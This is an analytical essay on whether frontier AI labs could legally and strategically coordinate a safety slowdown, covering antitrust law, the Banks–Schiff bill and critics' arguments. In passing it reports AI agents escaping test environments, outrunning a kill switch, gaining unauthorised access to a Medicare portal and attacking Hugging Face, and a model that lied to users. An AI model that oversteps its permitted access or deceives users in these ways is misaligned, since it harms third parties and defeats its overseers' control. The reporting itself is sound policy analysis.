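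OpenAI gave no figure for the cost, and it has a reason to emphasise that cost because it wants common standards that would stop careful companies from falling behind. It may also have had little choice about pausing. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that the pause followed a series of security breaches, including unauthorised access to government websites. Still, OpenAI paused while its rivals carried on, which a company would never do in the basic game.

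Stock-market listings should add to the pressure, because shareholders can sell when a rival pulls ahead, but a short delay did not stop Anthropic from raising money. The company told investors in October that it was delaying its next model by more than a month, and it raised $81.3 billion in November. Nobody knows what it would have raised without the delay, and investors might react differently to a delay of a year.

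Conditional promises, such as the one Anthropic made in June, are harder to interpret. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even if it knew its rivals had stopped. A company that means its conditional promise is therefore in the version of the game with shared losses, where it would stop if it were confident that the others would too. But a company that intends to race can safely make the same promise if it expects the condition never to be met.

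Such statements can also change. In January, Amodei said he would prefer a pause that everyone joined. By November, he was calling a stop or pause undesirable as well as infeasible, though he still wanted to slow down. The best evidence would be what a company did after its rivals had verifiably stopped, which has not happened yet.

### Reputation, staff and gains from acting alone

Companies also care about their reputations. In September, Altman said that OpenAI's shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Concern for reputation makes cooperation more valuable than the basic payoffs suggest. But companies can free-ride on public confidence in the industry, because a careless company benefits from the reputation of careful ones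 until it has an accident.

Employees can be more demanding than customers, because they know more about the models and rivals want to hire them. Altman told an all-staff meeting that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links the shift to resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so slowing down may have been less of a sacrifice than usual.

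Pressure also came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

A game with one payoff per company can't easily represent disagreements within a company. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider implausible but use as a worst case. They also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. An executive who is sure that rivals will always race has a reason to race too, and doing so confirms what the rivals believed about the executive's company.

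Sometimes a company gains by acting alone. Amodei, for example, says responsible practices won his company recruits, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Rivals may also follow, as OpenAI did when it took on outside evaluators after Anthropic committed to them by itself.

Rivals have been slower to copy measures that require bigger sacrifices. Anthropic's six-week delay had been public for only a few days by early December, and no other developer appears to have matched it.

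## The view that competition law stands in the way

A company that would hold back if its rivals did too must first reach an understanding with them, which US antitrust law may prohibit. Some executives and lawyers think this legal risk explains much of the companies' reluctance to cooperate, while others suspect it is an excuse. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

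### What US antitrust law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover most business contracts, since a café that promises to buy all its bread from one baker can't buy from another. The Supreme Court has therefore held that Section 1 prohibits only unreasonable restraints.

A violation requires an agreement. A company can decide by itself to delay a product, and its rivals can independently do the same, but they may be breaking the law if they agree to delay their products. A court can infer an agreement from what the companies said and did, even if it was never written down.

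Courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways:

- **Per se illegality.** The court condemns the agreement without considering its purpose or effects. Holland & Knight, a US law firm, lists price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and output restrictions as conduct of this kind. Two bakeries that agree to bake no more than 500 loaves a day can't defend themselves by proving that bread stayed cheap.
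- **The rule of reason.** The court weighs harm against benefit. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for instance by making possible a product that none of them could build alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, and the DOJ can prosecute serious violations as crimes. State attorneys general, customers and competitors can also sue. A private plaintiff who wins receives treble damages, or three times the proven loss.

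Suppose a court found that an illegal slowdown had made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less for six months. Ten million subscribers would have lost $120 million in total. The award would be triple that, $360 million, and any one of the companies could have to pay all of it. Felstead points out that federal enforcement policy does not bind the states. It does not bind subscribers either, so even a sympathetic administration can't promise AI companies that nobody will sue.

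### Applying the law to safety work

Technical warnings carry the least risk. When Anthropic tells Google about a new jailbreak, both companies remain free to decide what they sell, when and at what price. In a briefing republished on the legal site Mondaq, a law firm compares such warnings to the cybersecurity information that US officials already encourage companies to exchange. The risk grows if a warning reveals what an unreleased model can do or when it will launch, because rivals could adjust their own plans. It also grows if the recipients agree on a response. Companies that jointly ban a customer, for example, could face a claim that they had organised a boycott.

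Cross-testing also looks fairly safe under competition law in the form OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025. Each tested models the other was already selling, and neither promised to change or withdraw anything as a result. Musk's plan would be harder to defend, since each company would learn about its rivals' new models a week or two before launch. If the companies also agreed that a failed test would delay the launch, they would be agreeing about output.

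Courts usually apply the rule of reason to common standards, which can help customers compare products. But companies can also use a safety standard to shut out a rival. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of the American association that writes fire-safety codes to vote down plastic conduit. They followed the association's voting rules, but the Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that they had no immunity from antitrust liability. A standards body for AI would therefore need to do more than follow its own procedures.

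A coordinated pause is the most exposed of the four to an antitrust challenge, because the developers would be agreeing not to make or release products. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn "price-fixing and output limitation" per se. In that case, however, the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because teams have to agree on some things to have a competition at all. It still struck the limits down. AI companies could argue that a pause is similarly part of a joint safety project, but their argument would be weaker than the colleges' because each company can build and sell models without its rivals' agreement.

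The features that would make a pause hold are also the ones that would help a plaintiff. Felstead names four of them.

| Feature | How it makes a pause more effective | How it helps a plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Each company knows what the others have promised | It proves that an agreement exists |
| Duty to notify | Rivals learn quickly that a model has failed a test | It shows competitors exchanging sensitive information |
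| Verification | Companies discover cheating sooner | It creates a record of who held back, and for how long |
| Penalties for defection | Cheating pays less | They show that the companies enforced the restriction |

The law therefore encourages companies to choose the kinds of pause least likely to last, because a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit has reason to make no promises and to let no rival check on it.

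According to Holland & Knight, a court would be suspicious of an agreement that companies described as collectively slowing capability development. It would look more kindly on one they described as joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable. The second agreement is legally safer because it does not require the companies to pause.

Companies can face a lawsuit before they sign anything. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, the four subscribers sued over the alleged slowdown (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies made most of their agreement on the day of the essay, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed it. They also cite the employees' letter from July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They accept that each company may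 slow down by itself but object to the "shortcut" of doing so together.

To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that these public statements amounted to an agreement, which seems difficult because the companies kept releasing models. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, was at an early stage on 3 October, and no court had yet allowed the four plaintiffs to represent other subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

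Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. Such an objection would probably fail, because the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying since 1961, even for rules that would hurt competitors. Amodei and Altman can therefore campaign together for a law that slows AI down, though antitrust law may bar them from agreeing to the same slowdown between themselves.

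### The engineers who argued that competition was dangerous

The obvious defence of a pause is that unrestrained competition would endanger the public. An association of engineers tried this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics prohibited members from bidding against each other on price, so clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, making buildings and bridges less safe.

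The Court rejected the defence without considering whether that was true, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided, in passing the act, that competition produces better results, so an industry could not escape the law by arguing that it was an exception. Professional rules that regulate competition and make it work better could be lawful, but a ban on competitive bidding did not qualify.

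A good motive doesn't necessarily help either. *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients and had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean better legal defence. The Supreme Court accepted that their cause might be worthwhile but still found the boycott illegal per se.

Felstead thinks a court might be more generous to an AI pause because the possible harm is catastrophic and most of the people at risk have no part in any transaction with the developers. A pause triggered by a failed test would also be narrower than the engineers' ban, which covered every job whether or not it was dangerous. But the people who drive across a bridge don't usually hire the engineer, so harm to outsiders was part of the 1978 case too. The scale of the danger is the better distinction,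 and no court appears to have ruled on whether it is enough.

The case also limits what officials can offer. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow AI development (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One expert said that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. The same expert worried that an exception for safety would lead to exceptions for whichever other social goals were in fashion.

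### The case for legal relief

Felstead's argument holds even if companies would win in court. A company's chief lawyer has to weigh a safety benefit shared by the whole world against years of litigation that the company would face alone, so advising against a project is the safer choice even when it is probably legal. In an earlier Lawfare article, published in March 2026, he argued that the mere perception that officials might act can deter a cautious company.

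In comments to a US government agency in 2024, which Felstead quotes, Anthropic asked for guidance on what safety coordination existing law allows. Amodei went further in September 2026 and called for the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By the end of November he was asking Congress to make the limits compulsory. Felstead had already described legislation as the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

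The companies may have asked for more in private. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. If officials read a waiver for conversations narrowly, it would let companies discuss a slowdown but would not protect them if they agreed to one.

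Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the most detailed account of how legal caution could affect daily work. A researcher who finds a flaw may want to call a counterpart at another company right away. The company's lawyers can't give general permission for such calls, because the answer depends on the facts of each call, and a busy researcher may not bother to ask. Start-ups have fewer lawyers and may find it even harder.

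The article also describes a way the law could limit government testing. The administration has asked developers to give it up to 30 days with a new model before release. Suppose several companies would be willing to allow 60 days, but none wants to lose a month to its rivals. They could all agree to allow 60 days, but that would be an agreement to delay their products.

### Why officials say no exemption is needed

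Mondaq's briefing collects the replies of two current and two former officials. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, questioned the companies' motives. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the combination would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Lina Khan, his predecessor, wrote that existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective products and that "there's no AI exemption" from them.

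Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety coordination. He invited any frontier developer with a concern to discuss it, and said "they would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, argued that AI firms can make safe products without coordinating. He added that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

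These replies are more convincing about some kinds of cooperation than others. Kanter's "legitimate collaboration" plainly includes sharing information about threats, but he objects to an exemption that might protect a cartel. Khan says the government can punish a company for an unsafe product, but that power would not help two companies that wanted to slow down together before anyone was hurt. None of the four promised that a coordinated pause would be legal.

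OpenAI has sided with the officials, at least on whether companies can begin without an exemption. Altman wrote in response to Amodei's essay that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". Chris Lehane had already said something similar about OpenAI's plans for a voluntary standards scheme. A standards scheme carries less legal risk than a pause, so Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree more about which project to start with than about the law.

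Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts rejected an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance to a statute because officials can amend or withdraw guidance when the technology changes.

### What the existing tools cover

Companies already have several ways to reduce the legal risk of working together.

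| Tool | What it offers | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act (1984, extended in 1993 and 2004) | Courts must use the rule of reason for joint research, and partners who notify the government risk only single damages | Most agreements that restrict the partners' other research |
| DOJ business review letters and FTC advisory opinions | The agency says whether it expects to challenge a planned project | Suits by states and private parties, and urgent projects |
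| Joint DOJ–FTC statement on cybersecurity sharing (2014) | Reassurance about exchanging technical information on threats | Output, release dates and the pace of development |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | A statutory exemption for sharing information on cyber threats | AI risks outside cybersecurity, such as help with biological weapons |

The research act would suit a joint laboratory for alignment research, but not a pause, whose purpose is to restrict what the partners do in their own laboratories. Just Security adds that the act's notification process generally assumes a formal contract, which researchers who need to exchange warnings quickly won't have. The act also protects organisations that write standards through an open and balanced process, but not the companies that take part in them. Even if SAFA qualified, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would risk treble damages.

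Business review letters work better for a well-defined project. They often take months, but the DOJ can move faster. According to ProMarket, the department issued several letters during the COVID-19 pandemic to medical suppliers that wanted to work together on protective equipment and medicines. A letter does not prevent the DOJ from suing later, but it makes a suit much less likely.

In late 2024, the DOJ and FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been another source of reassurance for companies. The 2000 guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a joint project. The zones excluded per se violations, so they would not have protected a straightforward agreement to pause, but lawyers could learn from the guidelines how officials thought about joint research.

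In February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. According to Just Security, several research and policy groups, including RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, asked them to address AI security or safety. Woodward said in September that the DOJ was considering guidance on AI safety, and the Chamber's experts were still asking for it in mid-November.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the DOJ and FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies issued a statement that April to reassure the companies, but it did not bind private plaintiffs or states. Congress passed an antitrust exemption 20 months later, in December 2015. The exemption is temporary because the 2015 act has an expiry date. MeriTalk reported that a temporary extension would keep the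 act in force only until 30 January 2026.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, want to create a similar exemption for AI. They introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. The companion bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) has six Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Bob Latta.

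The bill covers six risks:

1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to endanger security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down.
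5. AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or serves one of the four countries.

Under the bill, companies could share information about these risks and help each other with them. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce the risks. Before a delay, they would have to send the DOJ written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. The bill does not limit how long a delay can last.

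The sponsors emphasise the first half of this. In a press release, Banks talks about defending American technology from "Communist China" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). A one-page summary from Schiff's office lists sharing threat information and assistance as what companies could do, and mentions "coordinated action" only when explaining that companies must give notice (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Yet the bill would permit a pause much like the one Alaga and Schuett proposed, if it addressed one of the six risks.

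A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Other purposes could account for only an insubstantial part of its conduct. This could be difficult to prove for a company that also had a commercial reason to slow down, such as OpenAI's shortage of computing power this autumn.

The bill states that the protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets. It does not repeat this for agreements to delay, where the main safeguards are the purpose test and the notice. The government could also seek a court order against companies that had acted in good faith, if it showed that their agreement would probably increase the covered risks overall. It might argue, for example, that a long American pause would help Chinese developers catch up.

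Unlike agency guidance, the exemption would also be a defence against private suits. It should help against suits by states too, because the bill uses the 2015 act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state laws that are consistent with federal law.

Progress on an exemption has been slow. Latta had put similar wording into the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* in June. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. The standalone bills went to the two judiciary committees the day they were introduced, and in late August FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* showed no further action in the House. No exemption seems to have become law since. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint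 of an Axios article from early December, reports "no new laws" in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### European law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and in 2021 it fined carmakers for agreeing to limit how well they cleaned up exhaust fumes. Article 101 exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than they need to and leave enough competition. Many joint research projects qualify automatically under a 2023 regulation. Felstead quotes one reason the regulation gives, that consumers gain from "a quicker launch" of new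 products. A pause would delay launches, so companies would have to show that it meets the exemption's conditions. They would be safer acting on duties in the EU's AI Act, because companies do not make an agreement by obeying the same law. The Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks.

### Has the law stopped a safety project?

No AI company has publicly documented a safety project that it dropped on legal advice. Such cases could have gone unreported, because lawyers' advice is confidential and a company gains little by revealing it. An article in Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, in off-the-record meetings, often blame their lawyers' antitrust worries for the lack of cooperation. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep companies from cooperating. It was written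 by people who work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

The best public evidence that antitrust concerns limit cooperation is testimony about distillation. Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that because of these concerns, the Forum's members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". If he is right, the cooperation that press accounts described in April was more limited than it sounded.

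Meserole's members want legal relief, so he had a reason to emphasise the obstacle. But copying hurts every member, so rivalry can't easily explain this gap, and the companies had little reason to use the law as an excuse. Antitrust law has therefore probably prevented some joint action, though in a case where cooperating would protect the companies' revenue as well as the public.

Other failures to cooperate are harder to blame on the law. Google took about four months to disclose its model's break-ins. A technical warning to other developers would have carried little antitrust risk, and a public statement even less. SpaceX has not joined the Forum, although lawyers for six other companies approved the Forum's information-sharing agreement after a year's work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an antitrust exemption.

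A pause is the hardest case to judge, because the legal and competitive explanations both predict that companies won't agree to one. Felstead is probably right that a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against signing such an agreement. But none of the companies is known to have offered its rivals a draft, so although they are aware of the legal risk, it is not known to have blocked a pause.

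Internal records could settle whether competition law has blocked cooperation if they showed that a company had approved and funded a joint project and then cancelled it after its lawyers objected. Companies could also produce evidence by asking the DOJ for a business review letter on a specific project. A refusal, or months without a reply, would support their complaint. No company appears to have announced such a request, despite Woodward's invitation.

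Passing the Banks–Schiff bill would test this view more directly. If companies then agreed to delay dangerous models, competition law had probably been holding them back, and if they still did nothing, rivalry would be the better explanation. But outsiders might struggle to tell which had happened, because the bill would keep the companies' notices to the DOJ secret.

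## The view that joint safety bodies are unnecessary or protect the leaders

Some executives would oppose a joint slowdown even if Congress made it legal. The most prominent are Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses and governments. Zuckerberg and Huang think each company should be responsible for its own models. Gomez wants common rules, but he doesn't want his largest competitors to write them.

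Not everyone at Meta shares Zuckerberg's view. The company's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* the same day Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

All three executives have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, Meta plans to release more open models, and Cohere seeks customers who would rather not depend on American labs. But the companies proposing joint bodies have commercial interests too, so the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

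### Whether each company already has reason to be careful

Zuckerberg answered Amodei's call for a slowdown on 15 September. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes his main point, that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". Companies are also liable if their systems cause harm. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months" to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. Zuckerberg also called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and said there should be more.

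Huang treats safety as an engineering problem. He called speed versus safe products "a false choice" and said that a company should pause if its product is unsafe and otherwise move as fast as it can. He told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that if the labs really can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*).

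Nvidia spends 80% of its research and development resources on verification, or checking that its designs work, according to 董静 in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. Huang thinks AI labs spend about 80% on capabilities and 20% on evaluating safety, and that they should gradually reverse the ratio. On his figures, that would cut their spending on capabilities by three-quarters, which would probably slow them down a great deal.

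But a chipmaker has an unusually strong reason to check its work. It can't easily fix a fault in a chip it has already sold, and its customers will demand their money back. The AI accidents of 2026 mostly harmed people who weren't the AI companies' customers.

*AI Round-Up* (2026), from the London law firm Fladgate, reports that by the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had escaped their test environments. All four already had reason to fear losing customers and being sued. In one case on 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. The round-up also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had overstepped their bounds.

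In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the public didn't learn of it until the prime minister announced it on 23 September. Customers can't punish a company for an accident they haven't heard about, and victims can't sue until they know who was responsible. Even if they could sue, no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that Amodei fears.

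Companies do respond to faults that their customers would notice. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was good at lying to users, as one would expect from Zuckerberg's argument. The incidents are also weak evidence for some of the alternatives. The body that Hassabis proposed would probably have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it would test finished models shortly before release. Those agents were still undergoing OpenAI's own tests, and one of the models was never meant for release. Embedded evaluators, or an earlier warning from Google, might have helped more.

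Zuckerberg's argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August, he writes that a lab that does not give its AI substantial computing power to improve itself "will inherently fall behind". Every lab therefore has a reason to do something he considers dangerous. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to keep up while still using most of it to serve people. He adds that labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if self-improving systems show any sign of harmful behaviour. That leaves room for a joint response, but he does not say who would organise it or how bad the signs would have to be.

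### Whether common rules would shut out smaller developers

Gomez accepts that AI "needs guardrails" but asks who gets to write them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's September essay, he calls the leading American labs "a cartel by any other name" and cites two precedents.

The first is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold, so it gave official status to three agencies. According to Gomez, the SEC never published criteria for how another firm could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies charged the companies whose bonds they rated. They later gave top ratings to mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

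His other example is a European antitrust exemption for carmakers, granted in 1985. The carmakers had argued that they needed control over who sold and repaired modern vehicles because these were complex and safety-critical. The European Commission rewrote the exemption in 2002 to give independent dealers and garages more freedom.

The rating agencies are the closer parallel. SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would decide who is qualified to audit AI companies, and the companies would presumably pay the auditors. Publishing the criteria for auditors would deal with part of the problem. In 2006 Congress opened official status to any rating agency that met set conditions, and several more firms obtained it. But the original three still dominate the market and get most of their fees from the companies they rate, so SAFA would also need to consider how auditors are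 paid.

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller compares Amodei's proposals to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for cheaper generics. He writes that Anthropic can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a ten-person start-up can't.

If a rule applies to every company, its fixed costs do take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing a model costs $5 million, for example, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on the test, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half.

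But the leading proposals, from Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, all target a small class of the most powerful models, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Hassabis's plan would exempt most start-ups, and SAFA's planners do not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round. Miller's ten-person company would not be covered unless it built one of the most capable models in the world. Cohere is no longer small. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times estimate that it will be worth around $20 billion after it combines with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

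The exemption for small developers might not last, though. If the threshold for testing stays where it is, more developers will cross it every year, because abilities that only the best models have today will later be cheap to reproduce. If the threshold rises as the best models improve, small developers will remain exempt, but nobody will have to test for a dangerous ability once it is common. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides which developers must pay for testing, and Gomez does not want his competitors to have that power.

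A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter what users ask and correct faults later. A developer that releases its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can do neither once people have downloaded them, and users can train the model to ignore its safeguards. An open model might therefore fail a test that an equally capable closed model would pass. This would burden open developers heavily, but it would also reflect a real difference in risk. Some people familiar with SAFA fear that it will make it harder for these developers to take part in setting standards, 李 reports.

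Zuckerberg objects more broadly to tight control of AI, which he told the New York Times would mean "abandoning our values". In his essay, he argues that no single AI could be good for everyone because people want different things, and that safety depends on a balance of power between many people with capable AI. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, one person with a superhuman hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the tool, people would use it to repair every system.

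This is a reasonable argument against giving one company or agency control of the technology. It is a weaker argument against common safety tests, because many companies could pass the same test and still build very different models.

It also assumes that defenders will keep up with attackers. Gomez, who shares Zuckerberg's suspicion of the leading labs, writes that the cost of cyberattacks is falling faster than defences are improving. Zuckerberg admits that there is little history to go on for biological weapons, and proposes tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of new treatments. Platformer objects that he redefines AI safety as a question of who holds power, when recent incidents raise doubts about whether anyone can control the systems. Giving everyone an AI agent would not help much if the agents did not follow instructions.

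### Whether slowing down would help China

When *Pacing the Frontier* came out, the economist Christian Catalini asked why Chinese developers would hold back just because American ones did, The Next Web reported. Trump has also rejected a slowdown because it would let China get ahead, according to Infocom. Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and that any policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk.

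He doesn't say how large the lead is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the most advanced American models by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. That estimate is almost a year old and reflects general capability, so the gap could have changed since then, and it could be wider or narrower in a particular field such as hacking.

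| Delay | Length | Share of a seven-month lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's review before release | Up to 30 days | 14% | 25% |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least 6 weeks | 20% | 35% |
| The pause proposed in the 2023 letter | At least 6 months | 86% | More than all of it |

The table shows the worst case, in which Chinese developers lose no time. A short delay looks acceptable and a long one much less so. The effect also depends on what the companies delay. If a review made every American model come out a month late, the lead in released models would shrink by a month but no further, since developers could train their next models in the meantime. If progress itself slowed, the lead would keep shrinking each year.

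If the leading American companies slowed down, Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat. They would have less to copy, if they depend on copying as much as Zuckerberg suggests. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

Huang's position is harder to classify. In July he told Axios (2026) that overreacting to fears about AI could weaken America's competitive edge. But when CBS News asked him in September about slowing down and about China, he said the country should go as fast as it can "irrespective of anybody else" (The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He would apparently want to go just as fast even if China were not competing.

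Jensen Huang told Klein that the United States and China need to cooperate on AI safety because an unsafe system in either country could harm both (冷眸, 2026, *黄仁勋最新访谈：美国真正该担心的，不是中国模型更强*). He also said that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese open models, which is probably too high. The figure resembles a 2025 estimate by the investor Martin Casado that covered only start-ups already building on open models. Still, rules that burdened American open models but not Chinese ones would give start-ups another reason to switch.

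Zuckerberg and Huang disagree about how to protect the American lead. Zuckerberg wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, but Huang would like to sell them there and thinks the restrictions may hurt American companies. Zuckerberg also defends distillation, though three of his competitors have reportedly worked together to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models.

He objects mainly to a fixed delay. He accepts that when American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking longer "may lead to safer solutions". He suggests that developers give the government unfinished versions of a model during training, so that officials can look for dangers and repair critical systems before the model comes out. The government would then see the model earlier than it would under Hassabis's plan.

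The China argument has little force against looser forms of cooperation, because companies don't have to slow down to warn each other about an escaped agent or test a model that is already on sale. It applies mainly to pauses, pacing and long reviews before release. Even for these, *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort because its signatories did not expect any company or country to slow down alone.

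### Whether the proposers could simply stop

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the chief executives and scientists who had signed the letter, "It is their company. They could just stop." Huang made a similar point to Klein, saying that AI labs are "companies with agency" and that nobody is forcing them to launch products they have not tested properly. He found it strange that a chief executive would need relief from antitrust and product liability law to control the speed of his own company.

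His remark about liability may not apply to Amodei, who asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* reports that officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have said, without naming the firms, that AI firms asked for protection from liability.

Huang is right when the danger is a company's own product. If a developer thinks its model is likely to break out of a test or help someone make a weapon, it should not need its rivals' permission to hold the model back. But if a company is worried about the pace of the whole field, stopping alone would not address that worry. The company can consistently want a joint slowdown and refuse to slow down alone, just as someone can support higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra.

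A company with no intention of slowing down could also use this defence, so what companies have done by themselves is better evidence of their intentions. When Sinofsky wrote in July, they had done little. Since then, OpenAI has paused some of its training and cancelled a model, and Anthropic has delayed its next model without waiting for its competitors. The charge that the companies proposing cooperation won't act alone is no longer accurate, but OpenAI acted after accidents of its own, and Anthropic's delay is short and may not slow the field much.

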